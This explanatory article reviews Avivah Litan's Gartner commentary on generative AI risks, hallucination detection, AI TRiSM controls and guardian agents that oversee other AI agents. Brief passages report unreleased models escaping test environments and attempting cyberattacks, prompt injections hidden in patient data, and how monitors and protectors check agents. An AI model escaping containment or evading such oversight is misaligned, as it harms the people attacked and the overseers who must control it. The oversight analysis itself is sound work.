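# Avivah Litan's public commentary at Gartner on generative AI risks

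## Who Avivah Litan is and what she warned of in 2023

Avivah Litan is a technology analyst who worked until June 2026 at Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice to businesses. From early 2023 she warned Gartner's clients and the press about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. Much of her commentary concerned large language models (LLMs), programs like the one behind ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language. She repeatedly warned about hallucinations, outputs that present false or unsupported claims as fact.

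Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $6.5 billion for the year, of which $5.1 billion came from its research and advisory arm, mostly through multi-year contracts. That arm had about 13,300 client organizations. The typical buyer works in an IT department and wants to know which technology to adopt, but Gartner also advises vendors on which products to back and how to price them. Gene Hall, the chief executive, told shareholders that AI would give the firm a long run of growth because executives would need guidance for many years. Gartner therefore has a commercial interest in clients taking AI risk seriously. This is a reason to check Litan's warnings against evidence from outside the firm where it exists, though it doesn't make them wrong.

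Litan worked on fraud and payments before she turned to AI. Gartner's profile, *Avivah Litan*, lists fifteen years at the World Bank, where she managed financial systems and more than 100 staff, and work as a journalist and columnist at The Washington Times. An older biography, Accounting Today's *Avivah Litan*, lists her subjects at Gartner as fraud detection, identity theft, authentication and payment system security. She also created the firm's research on user and entity behavior analytics, according to Datos Insights' *Avivah Litan*. Such software learns how each person and machine on a network normally behaves and raises an alert when that behavior changes.

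Litan's main work on AI was a framework called AI TRiSM, short for AI trust, risk and security management. Gartner uses the term for the practices and software that enforce rules on AI systems. For example, if a company has a written policy against pasting customer records into a chatbot, an AI TRiSM product would detect or block violations. Litan started and led Gartner's coverage of the subject. She is now a fellow in the fraud and anti-money-laundering practice at Datos Insights and advises companies independently.

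### Hallucinations, and systems that fail after testing

Litan gave the fullest early account of her concerns in Gartner's *Why Trust and Security are Essential for the Future of Generative AI*, a question-and-answer release published on 20 April 2023. Gartner's own newsroom asked the questions, so nobody pressed her for figures, and she gave none. She named five risks: hallucinations, deepfakes, exposure of private data, copyright infringement and cyberattacks.

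Litan said of hallucinations that training data could lead a model to give biased or wrong answers, and that people would find these hard to spot as the answers became more believable. Training data is part of the cause, but an LLM also writes by predicting which word is likely to come next, and a likely sentence may be false. SiliconANGLE's *AI hallucinations* (2024) opens with Dagnachew Birru, a research head at the software company Quantiphi, who asked ChatGPT how Gandhi had used Google's office software to resist the British. The chatbot replied that Gandhi had created a Gmail account to organize meetings. Bad training data can hardly explain that answer, since presumably nobody had ever written such a thing. The model continued from the false premise in the question.

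In the same article, Litan described a more specific complaint from clients. They had spent a long time on prompt engineering, which means writing, testing and adjusting a model's instructions until its outputs become reliable. They tested the system and put it into production, "and six weeks later, it starts hallucinating". Her account is second-hand, and she didn't name the clients, say how many there were or suggest a cause.

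The story is still believable, and it could be true even if nothing changed in those six weeks. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in a thousand wrong, at random. It has about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of passing a hundred tests without an error. If customers then ask it 25 questions a day, its first error will come after 40 days on average. The team would think the system had worked and then broken, when the fault was there all along and they had run too few tests to catch it.

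Sometimes a chatbot fails because its software has changed. After an update, the delivery company DPD's customer service chatbot swore at a customer and wrote a poem about its own uselessness. DPD had to apologize, though the incident caused nothing worse than embarrassment. Mohamed Elgendy, whose company Kolena sells testing tools for machine learning, told SiliconANGLE that new models would keep bringing new types of hallucination, so any fix would be temporary. More testing before launch helps with rare errors, but not with errors introduced by later updates.

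Litan also argued that even a low error rate can do damage: "Maybe inaccuracy rates are only 1% or 2%, but that's all you need." Her examples were a security team that chases the wrong problem and a customer who gets wrong information. She is right that small rates add up. At a 2% error rate, an employee who asks 50 independent questions has about a 64% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, and can't know which answers are wrong without checking all 50. But she overreaches by ignoring how the answers are used. A wrong detail in a draft of marketing copy takes an editor a minute to fix. One error can be enough to do serious harm in a legal brief, and a federal judge in New York sanctioned a law firm over a brief with precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

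Litan's figure of 1% or 2% was not a measurement, and it was lower than any rate on the leaderboard that SiliconANGLE cited. On that leaderboard, the search company Vectara ranked OpenAI's GPT-4 as the most reliable model at 3% and Google's PaLM 2 for Chat as the least reliable at 27%. Vectara has since replaced it with a larger and harder leaderboard for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scores on the old and new tests are not comparable.

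Definitions of an error also vary. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* separated answers that conflict with the real world from answers that depart from the user's instructions or the text the model was given. It ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second, with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus series close behind. A model can summarize a contract faithfully and still invent a court case when asked for one from memory. Comparing Litan's rate with a single current one would therefore be misleading, and a company has to measure errors on its own task. Her broader point, that hallucination is a lasting property of these systems and not a launch defect, has held up well, since vendors and universities were still building new tests for it in the GPT-5 generation.

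### Deepfakes, private data, copyright and attacks

Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings faked with generative AI to deceive. They work because people, and some automated checks, accept a familiar face or voice as proof of identity. Litan said in April 2023 that attackers had already used them to target politicians and celebrities, spread misleading information, and open fake accounts or break into real ones. Her example was the image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which did no harm, but she thought it gave a glimpse of fraud and reputational damage to come.

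The fraud Litan warned of has since occurred. In Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), her colleague Apeksha Kaushik reported on a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. In the previous twelve months, 62% of their organizations had experienced at least one deepfake attack that tricked people or exploited an automated process such as face recognition. An incident on an audio call was reported by 43%, and one on a video call by 37%. This evidence comes from Gartner itself, and respondents can count only the attacks they noticed, some of which may have caused no financial loss. But Litan's warning would still be justified even if the true share were half as large.

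Litan warned about data privacy. When an employee pastes a contract or source code into a chatbot, the text leaves the company. Litan said that these applications "may indefinitely store" what users type and might even use it to train other models, and that a security breach could then put it into the wrong hands.

Anyone who gets into a vendor's server can read the text stored there. If the vendor also uses that text for training, the model can reveal it to a stranger, because models sometimes repeat their training data. SiliconANGLE listed such leaks among the misbehaviors that worried businesses. A contract can forbid training and still let the vendor keep the text, so a customer who has heard only that a vendor does not train on its data still doesn't know whether the vendor stores it.

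Litan's "may" also covered every kind of account. Whether a vendor trains on the text and how long it keeps it depend on its terms, which can differ between an account that an employee opens alone and one that the employer negotiates. The warning was sound for employees who use whatever chatbot is at hand, but as a description of business services in general it was too loose to rely on, and still is. A buyer has to read the terms for the specific product and type of account.

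No contract resolves Litan's concern about data falling into the wrong hands. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI admitted in 2026 that its own AI agents, which act in other software as well as answer questions, had leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Litan had intruders in mind and did not mention leaks by a vendor's own systems. A promise not to train on customer data would not have prevented this leak.

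The copyright risk begins when developers train a model on internet text that includes protected work. The model may reproduce some of that work, and a user who publishes the output may infringe copyright without knowing it. Litan said that without source references or any way to see how a model produced its output, users' own scrutiny was "the only way" to reduce this risk.

Scrutiny is a weak defense against copied wording because readers can recognize only what they have read, so they will miss obscure passages. By early 2024 companies were already using another defense, setting up models to answer from documents they had vetted. SiliconANGLE described this method as rapidly gaining favor. An answer based on a company's own documents is less likely to borrow a stranger's wording, and the reader can check the answer against those documents. The risk remains, since the model still writes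 with what it learned in training. Litan had support on that narrower point from Rowan Curran, an analyst at the rival firm Forrester, who had seen no evidence that a model could trace an output to the facts in its training data.

A customer can also reduce the risk by getting the vendor to agree to pay its costs in a copyright suit. The copying may still happen, but the customer no longer bears the whole loss. "Only" was therefore too strong for any buyer who could choose how to set up the model or negotiate who pays. That buyer's remaining risk depends on what the vendor's promise excludes and on how courts treat a model's output, as distinct from its training.

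Cyberattacks were the last item on her list, and the one where events have most exceeded her description. In 2023 she expected attackers to write more convincing phishing messages and predicted "easier malicious code generation". In 2025 researchers at the security company ESET found PromptLock, a program that uses LLMs to generate ransomware and decides by itself whether to steal files or encrypt them, Westword reported. The find doesn't show that criminals had used the program. Better evidence of harm came the same year, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of being sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against roughly 30 targets and got into a small number of them. By April 2026 another of Litan's colleagues, Furtado (2026), in *Analyst Take*, was telling chief information officers that Anthropic's Claude Mythos marked a tipping point because AI could now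 turn software flaws into weapons faster than organizations could react.

She also complained that customers had no tools to audit vendors' safeguards against this risk and had to take the vendors' word for them. Vendors said that they trained their models to refuse malicious requests, and they emphasized red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weak points. The espionage case indirectly supports her point. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the misuse, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to investigate and publish.

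### Whether to pause, and who should govern

The first question in the April 2023 release was whether organizations should keep exploring generative AI or pause. An open letter calling for a six-month halt to the creation of more powerful AI had prompted the question. Kahn (2023) had reported on the letter three weeks earlier in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Litan replied that "generative AI development is not stopping" and that organizations needed a strategy for managing its risks now. She added that there were no suitable tools on the market.

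This was right as a forecast. The Guardian (2023) reported that, six months after its publication, the letter had gathered more than 30,000 signatures but not secured a pause. Its organizer, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, said technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them.

Litan's reply predicted that development would not stop but did not address whether it should, so a supporter of the letter could have agreed with all of it. This distinction hardly mattered to a company deciding what to do about ChatGPT. Avoiding the tool would not have slowed the laboratories, and the company's employees could open a chatbot in a browser whatever the laboratories did.

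Litan said developers "must urgently work with policymakers", including any new regulators, to set up oversight. New authorities have since appeared, but developers' cooperation has been patchy. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Yet the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software registry RubyGems, and has not said whether it reported another at an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about what the law requires may be part of the reason.

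The US government's most forceful step was very different from the joint work Litan had called for. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an export control directive it said it had received from the government. Both models were newly launched, and Fable 5 had been available for three days. Gartner (2026) described the directive as the first government intervention to block access to a live foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model on which other companies build.

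Litan once went well beyond business risk, in an interview for TechRadar's *It's kind of hopeless before you start*, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. She spoke of existential risks in which AI "stops taking instructions from human beings" and people become dispensable. She said that only the developers of the most advanced models could manage such risks, not companies that merely buy AI, so China, the European Union and the United States needed to agree on how to supervise them. She doubted that they would and was "very sceptical" that China would take part in any meaningful way. The article's title is her verdict on the attempt. She still thought the meeting worthwhile and expected it to lead to closer cooperation between Europe and the United States.

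She thought global governance was necessary but unlikely, an uncomfortable but consistent position. She did not explain how an AI might come to ignore its instructions or say how likely that was. The incidents of 2026 give her fear a little more substance. The Institute for Law & AI describes unreleased models that broke out of their test environments at AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. These failures of containment are still a long way from people becoming dispensable, but they happened at the developers, where she had said the matter would be decided.

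On whether strict rules would hold businesses back, Litan said there was "some proof" that security controls improve a model's performance, because a team that monitors a model learns what to expect of it and tunes it more carefully. She did not say what the proof was. Elsewhere in the interview she was more candid about the economics. She compared security spending to locking a house, where nobody can demonstrate the return because it is a burglary that doesn't happen. This second argument is more persuasive, and it fits someone who had spent years on fraud. She was confident that a company could cope with the everyday risks by taking "one application at a time, one control at a time".

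## The controls she recommends for chatbots

Litan's advice in Gartner's April 2023 release depended on how a company used the model. In out-of-the-box use, employees type questions directly into ChatGPT or a similar service, without modifying it. In what she called the prompt engineering approach, a company sends its own tested instructions to the model with each question, often from an application it has built for staff or customers. With out-of-the-box use, the company controls only its staff and its network, but with prompt engineering it also controls much of what the model reads.

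For out-of-the-box use, Litan told companies to review all output by hand for incorrect, misinformed or biased results, and to forbid staff to ask questions that expose sensitive company or personal data. Reviewers catch the mistakes they recognize or look up, but they will miss many plausible ones. The ban on sensitive questions works only on people who realize that it applies to them. A manager who pastes in a contract to get a summary may not think of that as exposing anything.

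She therefore wanted companies to watch for violations, using security products they already owned. A firewall can block ChatGPT on the office network, but not on an employee's own phone. Event-log software collects records from across the network, so it can show that somebody visited a chatbot, though usually after the fact and without the text they typed. A secure web gateway inspects traffic between staff and the internet, and can catch a script that sends customer records directly to a model without using a chat window.

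All three work best when the security team knows which services to look for. Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* reports an average of 66 generative AI applications per organization, though the company sells products to control them. Blocking by address also fails when a vendor adds a chatbot to software the organization has already approved.

Litan was probably right to focus so heavily on the company's own staff. She was the first-named author of Gartner's February 2025 guide to the AI TRiSM market, which forecast that internal policy violations would cause at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions through 2026, with malicious attacks causing the rest. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* quotes the forecast. The figure is less striking than it looks because internal violations include "misguided AI behavior" as well as oversharing by employees.

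Companies that engineer prompts need all of these controls and two more. Litan told them to protect any internal data they include in prompts on another firm's servers. Suppose a bank's chatbot attaches the customer's account record to every question. The model's vendor would receive these records thousands of times a day, and a rule about what employees type wouldn't help because no employee types them. The bank could remove names and account numbers, but a customer with an unusual job in a small town may still be identifiable.

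She also recommended storing vetted prompts as "immutable assets", which nobody can alter after approval, and thought companies might share or sell their best ones. Locking a prompt stops colleagues from rewriting a tested instruction and leaves an exact record of what the model was told to do. But a chatbot's answers also depend on the model, which the vendor can update, and on what users type, which nobody may have tested and which can include instructions designed to override the stored prompts. Her clients' complaint about prompts that failed six weeks after launch shows that vetting a prompt once isn't enough.

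### What it costs to check every answer

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 1% to 2% of them are wrong, the rate Litan once mentioned in passing. That makes 100 to 200 wrong answers a day. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each answer, checking all 10,000 takes about 333 hours, or some 42 eight-hour shifts, every day. Each reviewer would read 240 answers in a shift to find between two and five errors, and few people stay alert through work like that. Customers would also have to wait for a reviewer before getting a reply.

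Litan said that her measures for out-of-the-box use, including manual review of "all model output", also applied to prompt engineering. Such review makes sense for an employee who drafts ten emails with ChatGPT and reads each one before sending it, but it is impractical for a busy customer service chatbot.

Other analysts soon also said that companies couldn't rely on human review alone. Kathy Lang of the research firm IDC told Lucas Mearian of Computerworld in 2024 that having people judge a model's responses "isn't scalable", and that companies were starting to use other LLMs as judges. Litan's colleague Hung LeHong said at a Gartner conference that October that companies had to enforce their rules at scale and at speed, and that "you can't just use humans to do this", CIO Dive reported.

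An automated check can pick out the answers that a person should read. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model as a judge of whether answers were faithful to their source. It caught 67% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound ones. Applied to the imaginary company at a 2% error rate, those figures give the following day:

| | Manual review of everything | Review of flagged answers only |
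|---|---|---|
| Answers a person reads | 10,000 | 820 |
| Hours at two minutes each | 333 | 27 |
| Wrong answers among those read | 200 | 134 |
| Wrong answers nobody reads | 0 | 66 |

The work falls by more than 90%, which is why firms want such tools, but a third of the errors still reach users. Only about one flagged answer in six is wrong, and at a 1% error rate it would be one in eleven. These numbers are rough, because the answers in Sinha's test set came from an early version of ChatGPT and about half were false, and a stronger judge would probably do better. False alarms would still be a problem, since sound answers so outnumber wrong ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces a long queue.

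### How software looks for a false answer

Litan described three detection methods to Mearian. In one, software looks for the source behind an answer and treats the answer as a hallucination if it finds none. Current tools do this in more detail. *GSAR* (2026) describes how RAGAS splits an answer into single statements, uses an LLM to check whether the retrieved documents support each one, and calculates the share that are supported.

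A missing source suggests that an answer is wrong but doesn't prove it, because the answer may be true and absent from the company's files. A match doesn't prove the answer is right either, since the files may contain the same mistake or the matching text may refer to something else. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models fill in when they operate other software, such as a date in a booking form. In its two test sets, 51% and 57% of the hallucinated values also appeared somewhere in the conversation. For example, a customer might mention a birthday on 3 June and ask for a flight on 12 May, and the model might book the flight for 3 June. A simple text search would find that date in the conversation, so the checker has to work out what the date was for.

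Litan described another method, in which software compares the embeddings of the input and the output and flags an answer when the two don't "add up". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Mearian compared this to giving each hotel a number based on its price, amenities and location, so that a search for one hotel also finds others like it.

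An invented example shows how a false answer can get through. A shop's policy says "Customers can return opened items within 30 days", but its chatbot says "Customers cannot return opened items within 30 days". Suppose three numbers represent each sentence, measuring how much it concerns returns, how much it concerns deadlines, and whether it permits or forbids something. The policy gets (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) and the answer gets (0.8, 0.6, −0.1). Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, multiplies the lists number by number, adds the results and scales the total so that identical lists score 1. The score here is 0.99 divided by 1.01, or about 0.98. If the software accepts anything above 0.9, the false answer passes, because the sentences differ only on whether returns are allowed, which is what the customer asked.

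Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such neat meanings, but they fail in the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that extra grant money "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the contradiction scored as closer than the harmless rewording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to the way embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, because opposites tend to appear in the same contexts.

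Sinha's results suggest that this is a serious weakness in practice. A detector combining embeddings with related measures caught about 96% of artificial errors, made by pairing the answer to one question with the document for another, and raised no false alarms. When Sinha set it to catch about 95% of real model errors, it also flagged every sound answer in a set from ChatGPT, 88% in a set from six models and half in a set of biographies by the older GPT-3. Embeddings alone did no better on the ChatGPT set. A company that tested such a product on artificial errors before buying it would badly overestimate how well it works.

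Embedding checks are good at detecting off-topic answers but bad at detecting contradictions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes work that used low similarity to find translations that no longer reflected the original text.

The last method flags outliers, which are answers that lie far from the data most similar to the query. Litan said a person could then look up why an answer was an outlier. That is a sensible way to use the method, but a flagged answer may be correct, and the method will miss popular myths because they aren't outliers.

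Companies can also try to prevent errors. Litan told SiliconANGLE in 2024 that companies can use a prompt to instruct a model to use only their own data: "That won't stop hallucinations, but it reduces them." She was right on both counts. A model given the right document can still misread it or fill a gap with a guess. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* reports that 24% to 65% of answers contained hallucinations in its test of models working from pharmaceutical documents. The test shows that supplying documents doesn't eliminate hallucinations, but the company sells a detector and chose a difficult subject, so those rates shouldn't be applied to an ordinary help desk.

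### Whether suitable tools exist

AI TRiSM was meant to join such measures into one system. In *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective* (2023), Litan wanted legal, compliance, security, IT and data staff to work on it together, starting before a model went into use. By 2025 Gartner had divided the technology into four layers, which Mindgard, a security vendor, lists as AI governance, runtime inspection and enforcement, information governance, and infrastructure. If an employee asks the company chatbot what a colleague earns, AI governance covers the rule that the chatbot mustn't reveal salaries. Information governance should keep the payroll file out of its reach, and if that fails, runtime inspection can block the answer. Infrastructure controls protect the machines and software the chatbot runs on.

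It is less clear how much of this a company could buy in early 2023, partly because a Gartner post on the subject was muddled. *How Can You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), which ITPro Today reprinted from the Gartner Blog Network that January, said that AI TRiSM tools worked with any model, including "open-source LLM models like ChatGPT". Litan led Gartner's work on the subject, but the reprint credits only the blog network.

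ChatGPT was a closed model that OpenAI ran on its own servers and changed when it chose. The post's mistake in calling it open source matters because the post also said that companies could not govern open-source models with ModelOps tools, which manage a model from development through daily use. That was a fair description of ChatGPT because it was closed, but a company that downloads an open model can keep one version, test it and look inside it. Anyone who followed the post literally would have been wary of the models that offer the most control.

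The post recommended monitoring and application security tools for all kinds of models and mentioned a Gartner guide with sample vendors. Three months later, Litan said that no off-the-shelf tools gave users "systematic privacy assurances or effective content filtering" when using hosted models such as ChatGPT. Both statements can be true if the tools on sale could monitor a model's behavior but could not reliably remove errors or confidential text from a conversation.

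Her claim soon no longer described the market. At Gartner's October 2024 symposium, Litan named Holistic AI, Aim Security and Cisco's Robust Intelligence as suppliers of content anomaly detection, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The category has since grown. Gartner's *AI Security and Anomaly Detection Reviews and Ratings* covers products that detect hallucinations and data leaks while an application runs, and Blue Guardrails' comparison included hallucination checks from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

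At least one study raises doubts about whether these products are "effective." *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on requests and conversations that broke rules based on the EU's AI Act. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a filter catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 0.283 and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety 0.002. Microsoft built its filter mainly for things like violence and hate speech, so the near-zero score is little indication of how well it does that job, but it does show the risk to buyers of assuming that a general safety filter will enforce a particular policy.

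Hallucination detectors have had mixed results too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested the detector behind Vectara's original 2023 leaderboard on four datasets. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 54% to 76% and averaged 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Vectara has since replaced that version. Litan's 2024 advice to "continually validate" third-party software was well founded, and buyers need to run those checks with their own documents and rules.

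There is some evidence that the broader approach works. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) followed AI TRiSM in redesigning an application that writes medical reports, then tested it with five models. Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, which cut errors by about half. That is well short of the "up to 80%" of faulty information that Litan's colleague Mark Horvath said AI TRiSM could eliminate, in a Gartner (2023) release. Attacks that hid instructions in patient data still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 42%. Kearns credits the redesign as a whole, which included limiting the data and tools each part of the system could reach, so a company can't expect the same result from buying a filter.

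Litan's point about privacy has held up best. A filter on the customer's side can mask a card number before it leaves the company, but it is likely to miss a confidential plan that an employee has described in ordinary words. It also cannot control what the vendor does with the text that gets through, so the customer still depends on the contract.

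## Her case for using AI to supervise AI agents

A chatbot user has a chance to catch a wrong answer before acting on it, but an AI agent can send an email, change a record or pay an invoice itself. By 2025 Litan was warning companies about agents and proposing more AI as the remedy. She argued for guardian agents, Gartner's term for AI systems that review, monitor or block what other AI systems do. Gartner (2025) published her argument on 11 June 2025, in a release during its security conference near Washington.

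Litan argues that oversight of AI agents has to be automated, with guardian agents doing the work. Companies are giving agents more freedom to act and connecting them into multi-agent systems, where one agent hands work to the next without a person in between. Gartner predicted that 70% of AI applications would use such systems by 2028. Litan said these agents communicate "at breakneck speed", so people can't keep up with the possible errors and malicious activity.

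Her words in the release closely follow the description of a webinar she and her colleague Daryl Plummer hosted three weeks earlier, Gartner's *CIOs, Leverage Guardian Agents for Trustworthy and Secure AI* (2025). The description called guardian agents "not merely an option but a necessity".

Most of the argument is hard to dispute. Manual review is already impractical for a busy chatbot, and an agent may do harm before anyone reads about it. The last step is weaker, because AI doesn't have to do the checking just because people can't check everything. A company could let an agent reorder printer paper unsupervised but require a manager's approval before it spends more than $10,000. Litan's colleague Shiva Varma warned in a Gartner (2026) release that such approvals can degrade under time pressure and fatigue. But if there are only a few large purchases a day, the speed of agents is no reason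 to remove the manager.

Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* makes the more modest and more defensible claim that guardian agents let people oversee more by reducing the number of things they have to review.

### Three roles and one purchasing agent

The June release lists several threats to agents. Someone may feed an agent manipulated data. An attacker may steal the credentials it uses to log in to other systems, then control it or take data. The agent may interact with a fake or criminal website. It may also misbehave with no attacker involved, because of a flaw in its design or some outside event.

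Gartner described three roles for guardian agents in dealing with such threats. Reviewers check AI output for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block an agent's actions and permissions while it is working.

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent reads the stock records, compares prices on suppliers' websites, places orders and pays for them. The clinics need 400 boxes of gloves. The agent finds a criminal's copy of a well-known wholesaler's website, with gloves at 30% below the usual price, and drafts an order for 400 cases instead of 400 boxes.

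A reviewer compares the draft with the stock records, finds that the clinics need boxes and sends the order back. It does not flag the price, which matches the website. The agent corrects the quantity and prepares to pay. A monitor then detects that the agent has never paid this bank account and alerts the finance department. If the finance clerk is at lunch, the payment still goes through. A protector could hold the payment until the clerk replied, or remove the agent's permission to pay new accounts.

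Here only the protector prevents the loss, but it can also do the most damage when it is wrong. If the real wholesaler changed banks, it would hold a legitimate payment and the clinics might run out of gloves. In its explainer, Gartner expects guardian agents to develop from quality control to observation and then to protection. *Guardian Agents*, a post by OneReach.ai, which sells a platform for building agents, likewise describes most companies as starting with review and monitoring. That order is sensible, but a monitor that waits for a person can act only as fast as that person, and the automatic blocking that Litan's speed argument calls for comes last.

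The clinics could also have stopped this payment with a fixed rule against paying any account that finance hasn't approved. Litan allowed for this, since her description of guardian agents included "deterministic evaluations", checks that always give the same result for the same input. OneReach.ai describes applying fixed rules first, then statistical comparisons with normal behavior, and using language models only for the remaining cases. Most events go no further than the rules, so a well-designed guardian agent would consist largely of ordinary software.

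### The hijacking warning and the Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames North Korean hackers, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). North Korea denies responsibility.

Greig (2026) reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that Binance's own account of the attack includes "compromised internal AI tooling". The campaign began in June, when an engineer who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance replaced the machine, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and the rest of the team. They also used fake recruitment interviews and an advanced method of authorizing transactions.

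Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thought the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal said the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. The other steps were familiar, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal said "none of it required a model."

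The theft supports the general warning that attackers can turn a company's own AI against it. It is weaker evidence for the specific threat in Gartner's release, because Segal described an internal tool, not an agent acting on its own. It is also unclear whether a guardian agent would have prevented the loss. One might have flagged the odd use of the tool on 20 October, but it could hardly have detected a fake job interview. A narrower deployment permission would have made the attack harder without any AI. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reported that the company was responding in part by increasing its investment in AI-enabled detection.

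In February 2026 Litan, Plummer and others published Gartner's first Market Guide for Guardian Agents, which defines the product category and lists representative vendors without ranking them. Polygraf AI, one of the vendors listed, quotes the guide's forecast that internal policy violations, rather than attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorized agent transactions through 2028. This extends a similar forecast in the AI TRiSM guide by two years. Both forecasts count transactions regardless of size, so the Binance theft would barely affect the percentage, and a company that planned its defenses around policy violations could still lose most of its money to the remaining transactions.

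### What the webinar poll shows

The June release cited a poll from the May webinar as evidence. Of 147 chief information officers and other IT leaders, 24% had deployed a few AI agents (fewer than a dozen) and 4% more than a dozen. Half were researching and experimenting with agents, and 17% had not done so but planned to deploy them by the end of 2026. The release doesn't include figures for the remaining 5%.

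People who spend an hour hearing about supervising AI agents are more likely than most to have agents or want them, so the poll doesn't show what companies in general were doing. A much larger Gartner survey at about the same time found less use. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, an anonymous set of notes on the guide, reports that 17% of the survey's 2,501 respondents in May and June 2025 had deployed agents and 42% planned to within twelve months. Mogilevsky (2026), in *Astrix Named in the Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, also cites the 17%.

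The webinar's equivalent figure was 28%. Even if its audience had been a random sample, the margin of error for 147 people would be about seven percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference probably comes from who attended and how each survey worded the question. Results also depend heavily on how a survey defines an agent. An article by the security vendor Orchid Security in The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey by the investment firm Team8, which counted "any system that can answer and act" and found that nearly 70% of enterprises already ran agents in production.

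The webinar's audience was probably keener than average, so its low numbers are more informative than its high ones. Only about six of the 147 had more than a dozen agents, so the large multi-agent systems in Litan's argument were mostly still to come, even among people interested enough to attend. Of 125 respondents, 52% said their agents did or would work mainly on internal administration such as IT, HR and accounting, against 23% for customer-facing work. The release didn't include any question about losing control of an agent or wanting AI to supervise one, so the poll can't show demand for guardian agents.

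The urgency of her case depends on how those numbers change. AgilePoint, a software vendor that offers the Market Guide to prospective customers, advertises it with a forecast that a Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15. A company with 15 agents could assign each one a named employee to approve its important actions, but nobody could supervise 150,000 by hand.

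### Three forecasts with three measures

Gartner has published three different forecasts for guardian agents, which are easy to confuse. The one in its June 2025 release was for their share of the market. The other two appeared in its Market Guide, and IT Brew reported them in a March 2026 interview with Litan.

| Forecast | Due | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian agents make up at least 10% to 15% of agentic AI markets | 2030 | Vendors' sales of guardian agents and of all agentic AI |
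| Companies spend 5% to 7% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents, up from under 1% | 2028 | Itemized budgets from a broad sample of companies |
| More than 70% of companies no longer need about half of their existing systems for protecting agent activity | 2029 | Lists of the same companies' security systems in 2026 and in 2029 |

None of these predictions is due yet. Only the poll's is close to its date: 17% planned to deploy agents by the end of 2026, and Gartner could check this by asking the same people again. Gartner could also publish how it arrived at the starting figure of under 1%, since nobody can measure the rise without a reliable starting point.

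Gartner seems to have lowered the market forecast already. According to the anonymous notes, the Market Guide put guardian agents at 6% or more of the agentic AI market by 2030, worth over $3 billion a year. AgilePoint's page confirms the dollar figure. The notes also give the guide's estimate of the whole market as $52.6 billion, so the earlier forecast of 10% to 15% would be $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion. Gartner would have had little reason to write 6% if it still expected at least 10%, although both forecasts could come true because 6% is only a minimum.

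The spending forecast remains ambitious. According to the notes, the whole market will grow by 46.3% a year, which would make it about 2.1 times as large after two years. For guardian agents to go from 1% to between 5% and 7% of the market in that time, spending on them would have to grow roughly eleven- to fifteenfold.

Even with good data, someone would have to decide what counts as spending on guardian agents. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build supervision into their platforms for running agents, often without pricing it separately. Gartner has since started covering AI agent management platforms as a separate market. *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026) announced IBM's place in Gartner's first ranking of such products that November, and IBM was also on the Market Guide's list of guardian agent vendors. If a company buys an IBM platform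 partly to control its agents, an analyst could assign all, some or none of the price to guardian agents. Gartner's forecast was 5% to 7%, so that choice could determine whether the forecast was right.

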